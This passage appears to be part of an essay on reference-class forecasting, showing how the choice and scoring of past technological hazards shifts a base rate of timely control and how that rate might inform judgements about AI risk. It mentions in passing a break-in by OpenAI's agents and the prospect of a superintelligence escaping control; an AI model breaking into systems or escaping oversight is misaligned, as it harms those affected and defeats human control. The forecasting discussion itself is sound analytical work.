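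Combining criteria shortens the list quickly. Six of the seven hazards were real and severe, but only three of those, ozone depletion, nuclear weapons and climate change, score 4 or more for novelty. Concentration then removes climate change and speed removes ozone depletion, leaving only nuclear weapons. The order in which the criteria are applied does not affect the final list, but it does affect the success rates along the way. For example, applying concentration before novelty gives 50 per cent and then 100, while the reverse order gives 67 and then 100. A compiler who stops early can choose among these rates, so it is safer to decide on the full set of criteria first and report only the final rate.

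### All 127 possible lists

Each of the seven cases can be included or left out, which gives 127 possible lists, not counting the empty one. The table shows how their success rates are distributed under timely control.

| Success rate | Number of lists |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 |
| 20% to 43% | 49 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 60% to 75% | 22 |
| 100% | 7 |

About half of the lists have a success rate below 50 per cent and fewer than a quarter have one above it, as one would expect with four failures and three successes. But someone who is free to choose the cases can get a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent.

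People who doubt this kind of forecasting call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with a list that favours its own view. Freitas-Groff considers the objection informative but not very damaging, since some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results can still suggest a reasonable range. He also thinks it useful to see which classes a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low figure.

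A list can reach 100 per cent only if it has three or fewer cases, and zero only if it has four or fewer. The 29 lists that contain at least five of the seven cases have rates from 20 to 60 per cent, and the eight that omit at most one case have rates from 33 to 50 per cent. Anyone who quotes a figure outside 20 to 60 per cent must have left out at least three of the standard cases, and it is reasonable to ask which ones and why.

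This is a good test for arguments that use only these seven cases, but it doesn't show that the true rate lies between 20 and 60 per cent. Those limits come from a list of three successes and four failures, and a different standard list would have different limits.

### The two most disputable verdicts

Most of the seven verdicts are fairly uncontroversial. Few people would say that tobacco was controlled in time, or that the ozone treaty failed. Recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons are the hardest to score. Recombinant DNA may not have been dangerous, and nuclear weapons could count as a success so far, an unresolved case or a failure.

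One argument for scoring nuclear weapons as a failure is that the bombs of 1945 killed enough people to cross a threshold of 100,000 deaths. Another is that avoiding war over Cuba may have been luck. If the odds of war were as high as Kennedy thought, the good outcome is weak evidence of good control. That is a strong reason to give the case less credit, but a test based on outcomes can't score it as a failure because of a war that never happened.

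The last argument concerns fallout from weapons tests. Norwegian People's Aid expects it to cause at least two million extra cancer deaths, which is over the million-death line. A US government study, reviewed by the National Academies, estimated about 11,000 excess deaths among Americans, most of them from thyroid cancer. Americans were then about one-seventeenth of the world's population. If everyone had been exposed as much as they were, the world total would be just under 200,000, well below the line.

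The two estimates are hard to compare because fallout did not spread evenly and the larger figure includes deaths expected far into the future. Tilman Ruff, who contributed to the larger estimate, told AFP that radiation is much more dangerous than people used to think. If so, older estimates would be too low. Whether fallout crosses the threshold depends on which estimate a compiler accepts, so neither verdict is firm.

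The counting rule treats fallout as a separate hazard from nuclear war, so someone who follows it adds fallout to the list and leaves the verdict on war unchanged. Fallout would turn a success into a failure only for someone who counts nuclear technology as a single case.

The next table combines the possible verdicts on the two cases. Ozone depletion stays a success, and the other four stay failures.

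| Recombinant DNA | Nuclear weapons succeed so far | Nuclear weapons dropped | Nuclear weapons fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a full success | 43% | 33% | 29% |
| Counts with a weight of 0.4 | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| Dropped as a false alarm | 33% | 20% | 17% |

The verdict on nuclear weapons changes the success rate most, by 14 to 17 percentage points depending on the row. The verdict on recombinant DNA changes it by 10 to 13 points. Together, the two verdicts can lower the rate from 43 to 17 per cent.

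The reason is partly arithmetic. In a list of *n* cases, turning one success into a failure lowers the rate by 1/*n*, which is 17 percentage points for the six real hazards. Dropping one of their two successes lowers it by 13 points, while dropping one of the four failures raises it by only 7. Dropping a success changes the rate more because the list has fewer successes than failures. Excluding climate change as too unsettled, for example, raises the rate only from 33 to 40 per cent.

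How a compiler scores nuclear weapons matters even more once the compiler applies other criteria. Among the real hazards, scoring nuclear weapons as a failure lowers the success rate from 50 to 25 per cent for the concentrated group and from 67 to 33 per cent for the novel group. It lowers the rate for the fast group from 100 per cent to zero, because nuclear weapons are the only real hazard in it.

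Partial credit gives a figure between these extremes. For the six real hazards, the rate is 23 per cent with the earlier credit of 37 per cent (a yearly war risk of 1 per cent) and 32 per cent with the credit of 90 per cent (a yearly war risk of 0.1 per cent). These two rates are closer together than the rates for success and failure.

Counting eventual rather than timely control as success changes the verdict on one of the six real hazards, leaded fuel, and raises the success rate from 33 to 50 per cent. Changing the verdict on nuclear weapons would move the rate by the same amount. People who disagree about leaded fuel can both be right, because some are asking whether it was controlled in time and others whether it was eventually controlled, whereas people who disagree about nuclear weapons are asking the same question and reading the record differently.

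### Adding hazards beyond the seven

The standard list has no special authority, and adding other well-known hazards, such as DDT, thalidomide and chemical weapons, could easily change the success rate.

**DDT** probably counts as a success. Farmers used the insecticide heavily after the Second World War, and it spread through food chains around the world and thinned the eggshells of birds of prey. Many rich countries banned most uses in the 1970s, and a later treaty limits it mainly to controlling disease-carrying insects. Many of the birds recovered, so the damage was not irreversible, and nobody has shown that DDT killed a million people. But it stays in the environment for decades and its long-term effects on health remain uncertain, so a cautious compiler might leave the case unresolved.

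**Thalidomide** shows why the severity threshold matters. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died, before manufacturers withdrew it in the early 1960s. The toll was far below a million deaths, so the case would pass the test of timely control. The severity threshold excludes it. Otherwise it would raise the success rate, even though most people would call it a terrible failure of drug safety.

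Whether **chemical weapons** count as a success depends on how the compiler defines the hazard. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Governments banned its use in 1925, and although several armies broke the ban, the great powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. A treaty that took effect in 1997 also banned possession, and by 2023 its members had destroyed the stockpiles they had declared. As a weapon of war, gas therefore passes the test of timely control. But Nazi Germany murdered well over a million people in gas chambers, so gas fails the test if the hazard is the use of poison gas to kill people. The counting rule favours treating battlefield use and the gas chambers as separate hazards, because the laws of war governed the first but could not have stopped the second. A compiler who splits them has to include both.

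Starting from the six real hazards, the rate moves as follows:

| Cases added to the six real hazards | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| DDT as a success | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| DDT and chemical warfare as successes | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| DDT, chemical warfare and thalidomide as successes | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| DDT as a success, all killing with poison gas as a failure | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| DDT and all killing with poison gas as failures | 2 of 8 (25%) |

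Adding three cases can turn a record of mostly failures into one of mostly successes, and adding two can lower the success rate to one in four. The largest change comes partly from thalidomide, the hazard with the weakest grounds for inclusion.

The counting rule requires splitting nuclear technology, which adds test fallout and reactor accidents and raises the number of real hazards from six to eight. Reactor accidents count as a success because their toll is far below a million. If fallout counts as a failure, there are three successes in eight, or 38 per cent. If it counts as a success, the rate is 50 per cent. The same governments controlled all three nuclear hazards, so each could instead be given a weight of one third. The rate is then 28 per cent if fallout is a failure and 33 per cent, the same as before the split, if it is a success.

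Adding hazards from memory would again favor famous ones, so a compiler should add every hazard that meets the criteria from a catalogue such as Lawless's. A longer list would also make each verdict matter less. With 60 hazards, changing the verdict on nuclear weapons would move the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

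## Checking the criteria for bias and judging what the rate proves

Readers of somebody else's list usually see only the cases and the success rate, not the choices behind them. Four questions catch most of the bias:

1. Did the compiler write the criteria before knowing the outcomes?
2. Does each criterion exclude successes and failures alike?
3. Would the compiler still accept the criterion if it moved the rate the other way?
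4. Does the rate survive reasonable changes to the criteria?

### Asking about the criteria

People who write criteria for dangerous technologies almost always know already how famous hazards such as tobacco turned out, so an early date on the document proves little. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a comment on how researchers prepare data, warns that stating a hypothesis in advance can even encourage people to construct data that fit it. A better check is whether the compiler also applied the criteria to hazards whose outcomes they had not looked up. Lawless's pool of more than 200 episodes is good for this because few people remember most of them.

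Counting is enough to answer the second question. The table below uses timely control. Its first row starts from all seven standard cases, and the other rows start from the six real hazards.

| Criterion | Successes excluded | Failures excluded | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop probable false alarms | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 43% to 33% |
| Drop unresolved cases | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 33% to 25% |
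| Keep novelty scores of 4 or more | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 33% to 67% |
| Keep fast hazards | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 33% to 100% |
| Keep ten or fewer producers | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 33% to 50% |

Some of these criteria are very lopsided, but that does not prove bias. A criterion that removed three of the six real hazards at random would remove only failures one time in five. A criterion can also be lopsided for a good reason, since removing false alarms can only remove successes. Readers can use a lopsided count to see which criteria most need a justification.

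The third question is whether each criterion is applied to every case. An optimist might leave out tobacco because smokers choose to take the risk, but drivers do too, so the car, Gates's favourite success, would also have to go. A pessimist might leave out ozone depletion because spray cans had a ready substitute for CFCs. Leaving it out would lower the rate from two in six to one in five. But asbestos and leaded fuel also had substitutes, so applying the criterion to every case removes them too. That leaves one success in three, and the rate returns to 33 per cent.

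### Running every defensible version

The fourth question is the most useful and takes the most work. A compiler can answer it with a method from psychology called multiverse analysis. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) noticed that researchers make many small choices when they prepare data, such as whom to exclude, and usually report the result of only one combination. They proposed running the analysis under every reasonable combination and reporting all the results.

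Their example was a 2013 study which reported that single women were less religious during the fertile days of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for five of the study's choices, mostly taken from other papers by the same researchers:

- five ways to decide which days count as fertile
- two ways to estimate when the next period would start
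- three ways to sort women into single or committed
- three rules for excluding women with irregular cycles
- two rules for excluding women who were unsure of their dates

That makes 180 combinations, 60 of which were self-contradictory. The published result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave a significant result. In a second, larger study, the same effect was significant in 88 of 210 combinations.

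A multiverse analysis also shows which choices matter. The second study's results on social attitudes depended almost entirely on how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". Steegen and colleagues concluded that future studies should word that answer more clearly. They also point out that researchers who fix their choices in advance still need a multiverse analysis, because they otherwise see the result of only one combination of choices.

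The same can be done with the seven hazards. Suppose a compiler is unsure about three choices:

- whether to count recombinant DNA in full, give it a weight of 0.4 or leave it out
- whether to score nuclear weapons and climate change as they stand, give each half credit or drop both
- whether to add no further criterion, keep only novel hazards or keep only those with few producers

These give 27 lists. Three keep only novel hazards and drop the unresolved ones, which leaves at most two cases in each and a rate of 100 per cent. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, recommends checking whether each combination is defensible as a whole, since choices that are reasonable separately may not be reasonable together. A base rate from one or two cases is not defensible, so excluding these three leaves 24 lists.

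| Further criterion | Lists | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 25% | 43% |
| Ten or fewer producers | 9 | 33% | 60% |
| Novelty of 4 or more | 6 | 67% | 75% |

The choice of a further criterion affects the rate most. Without one, how we treat recombinant DNA changes the rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, and how we treat the unresolved cases changes it by no more than 8. People who disagree about the rate should therefore focus on whether novelty or concentration is relevant rather than on exactly how much credit to give nuclear weapons.

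The 24 rates average 49 per cent. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging as a first step when all the options are plausible, but Short and colleagues distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones, which are interchangeable ways to answer the same question. The three treatments of recombinant DNA are arguably equivalent. Keeping only novel hazards is not equivalent to keeping all of them, because it changes the question to how often people control *new* technologies. The compiler should therefore publish a separate range for each question instead of a single average, which would also shift if somebody added a second novelty threshold.

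A multiverse analysis can't correct a fault that every version shares, such as using seven hazards that are all famous. Steegen and colleagues also concede that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective, and a compiler who wants a particular answer can leave out the options that would change it.

### Cases that influence each other

The outcomes of the seven cases were not independent, although the calculated ranges assumed they were. Midgley developed both the lead additive and CFCs. The US EPA had to deal with lead, asbestos and CFCs, and governments partly modeled the 1992 climate convention on the ozone agreements.

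Related cases carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Under a standard formula, *n* cases whose outcomes have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent cases. Six hazards with an average correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about 6/2, or three, independent cases. Nobody has measured the correlation for technological hazards, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

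With the same correlation, a list of 60 hazards would provide less information than five independent ones, and no list, however long, would provide more than five. Adding cases from different countries, industries and decades would help more than adding a hundred chemicals regulated by the EPA, because the varied cases should lower the correlation itself.

The chance of success may also change over time. If regulators learn from earlier hazards, as Crawford believes, an average over the past century understates the chance of success in the next one. The real hazards fit this fairly well. The warnings about asbestos, leaded fuel and tobacco came in 1898, 1922 and 1939, and all three are failures, while the 1974 warning about ozone led to a success. Climate change doesn't fit, since scientists advising President Johnson warned about carbon dioxide in 1965. Industries learn too. Tobacco companies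 became very good at casting doubt on research, and later companies could copy them. With so few cases, we can't tell which side has learned faster.

### Giving similar cases more weight

An inclusion criterion gives every past hazard a weight of one or zero. A compiler can instead give each hazard a weight between zero and one, based on how closely it resembles the danger in question. The formula for the rate is the same as for doubtful false alarms. The table applies invented weights to three cases.

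| Case | Outcome | Weight for slow harm from a popular AI product | Weight for a sudden AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Success | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tobacco | Failure | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear weapons | Success so far | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted rate** | 67% without weights | **31%** | **92%** |

The successes make up 0.4 of a total weight of 1.3 for slow harm, and 1.1 of 1.2 for a sudden disaster. The same three cases therefore support pessimism about slow harm and optimism about sudden disasters, which is reasonable if the weights themselves are reasonable.

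But the 92 per cent rate depends almost entirely on counting nuclear weapons as a success, which is the most disputable verdict on the list. Counting them as a failure would reduce the rate to 25 per cent. The uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, and here it is less than two in both columns.

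Using weights still requires judgement. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing a reference class already assumes some idea of which events are similar. Weights make that idea explicit, so a critic can dispute a particular number.

Weights can also correct for related evidence. Freitas-Groff starts by weighting his estimates equally, then gives less weight to those that are largely two approaches to the same figure. Counting each of the three nuclear hazards as a third of a case follows the same principle.

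### Whether reference classes work for AI

People who accept all these precautions still disagree about whether any list of past cases is much evidence about AI. In a 2023 interview, Kahneman said he was no longer the expert on choosing a reference class, but he thought Flyvbjerg would advise using more than one and looking at the statistics for all of them. Under that advice, a forecast is probably about right if the statistics roughly agree and needs more thought if they don't.

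For AI, different reference classes give very different estimates. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combines the classes. His class of known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons, gives an average of about 0.005 per cent over fifty years. The class based on what happened to other species when intelligent species appeared gives 6.7 per cent, more than a thousand times as high.

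Yudkowsky thinks reference class forecasting fails in cases like this. He thinks it works for questions such as how long one's Christmas shopping will take, where last year's trip and this year's are the same kind of event. Under his proposed test, if the new case differs from the past examples more than those examples differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy and shouldn't claim the method's good record.

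The test is sensible, but applying it to AI brings back the original disagreement. On the novelty scale used earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor's view puts AI within the range of the seven hazards, while Yudkowsky's own view puts it outside. The test is also too easy to pass if the examples differ widely. Ozone depletion and tobacco have so little in common that almost any new hazard would resemble one of them about as much as they resemble each other. The cases in a class should therefore also resemble each other closely, and the seven standard cases do not.

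Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objects mainly to the term "outside view". He found people using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting any claim that sounds strange, as well as for using reference classes. Evidence for the original method, using reference classes, then makes the others seem credible too. He proposes dropping the term and naming the actual method, with "analogy" for comparisons that rest on a few loosely similar cases. By that standard, most arguments from the seven hazards are analogies. A rate from a few hundred systematically collected hazards would better fit the name "reference-class estimate".

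One critic of the proposal worried that people would rely too much on their own detailed theories instead, and gave an example from AI. Some people argued that AI had recently reached the intelligence of insects, so human-level AI would follow once computers were as powerful as human brains. But the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already compared the much weaker machines of earlier decades to insects. A forecaster who knew this would have trusted the new comparison less. Another participant suspected that Bostrom had been joking, so it is disputed whether his comparison belongs in this small class.

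Freitas-Groff agrees with Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a discussion, not end it. His results also show which assumption each estimate depends on. People who expect AI to affect humans as humans affected other animals should worry much more than people who treat it as one more item on a list of feared catastrophes. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the classes separate, but it does not show which assumption is correct.

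The most sceptical position comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can use the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of data. Extinction by AI has no comparable class. Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference one of "degree, not kind".
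- **A theory of how the event happens.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has such a theory for AI.
- **A forecaster's judgement.** In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among skilled forecasters.

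A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except that they never forecast below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of the first scoring better than the second. Somebody who greatly exaggerates very rare risks could therefore have an excellent record.

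More data about today's AI would not be enough to estimate the risk from future systems. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would give a very low risk of extinction, but that the estimate would apply only to current systems, not the future ones people fear.

These objections are strong against extinction estimates, which have no past extinctions to draw on, but weaker against a rate of timely control, which is based on real failures as well as successes. A list of hazards can show how often governments acted before a million people died, but not how likely a superintelligence is to escape.

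Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to public policy, where governments owe people an explanation for burdensome restrictions. They accept that past catastrophes offer qualitative lessons, and they recommend policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Critics reply that these policies should also be adequate if the risk turns out to be high. This is fair, because a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it.

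### From the rate to a judgement about AI

A fair rate is a starting point that should be adjusted for evidence about AI itself. Freitas-Groff recommends converting the rate to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. That ratio is how common the evidence is among hazards that people controlled in time, divided by how common it is among the others.

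If the starting rate is 33 per cent, the rate for the six real hazards, the odds of timely control are 1 to 2. Two facts about AI might change these odds. The break-in by OpenAI's agents gave people an early and fairly harmless warning, but dangerous abilities also spread quickly through downloadable models. The next table gives invented figures for how many of 300 imaginary past hazards shared each feature.

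| Hazards remaining | Controlled in time | Not controlled in time | Odds | Chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 100 | 200 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Those with an early, fairly harmless accident | 60 | 60 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Those that also spread quickly beyond the first producers | 12 | 36 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Early accidents happened with 60 per cent of the controlled hazards and 30 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2. Quick spread happened with 20 per cent and 60 per cent respectively, a ratio of one third. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 2 by both ratios gives 1/2 × 2 × 1/3 = 1/3, or a 25 per cent chance of control. This assumes that, within each group, hazards with early accidents are as likely as the rest to spread quickly.

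The result should reflect the uncertainty in the starting rate. The same evidence would lower a starting rate of 25 per cent to 18 per cent, and one of 43 per cent to 33 per cent. The compiler also has to avoid counting a feature twice. If the starting rate comes only from hazards with few producers, it already accounts for the small number of leading AI companies, which shouldn't raise the odds again.

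Very strong evidence makes the starting rate almost irrelevant. Someone who finds the case that superintelligence would escape control very convincing might use a likelihood ratio of 1/50, which lowers a starting rate of 33 per cent to about 1 per cent and a starting rate of 60 per cent to about 3 per cent. Someone who thinks the case provides no evidence would use a ratio of 1 and stay at 33 or 60 per cent. Debating past hazards such as asbestos would not resolve their disagreement about AI, because it comes from the likelihood ratio.

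The updated 25 per cent chance of timely control also assumes that AI can cause mass harm, because the compiler removed false alarms. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can cause mass harm would multiply that by the 75 per cent chance of failure, which puts the overall chance of mass harm at about 38 per cent.
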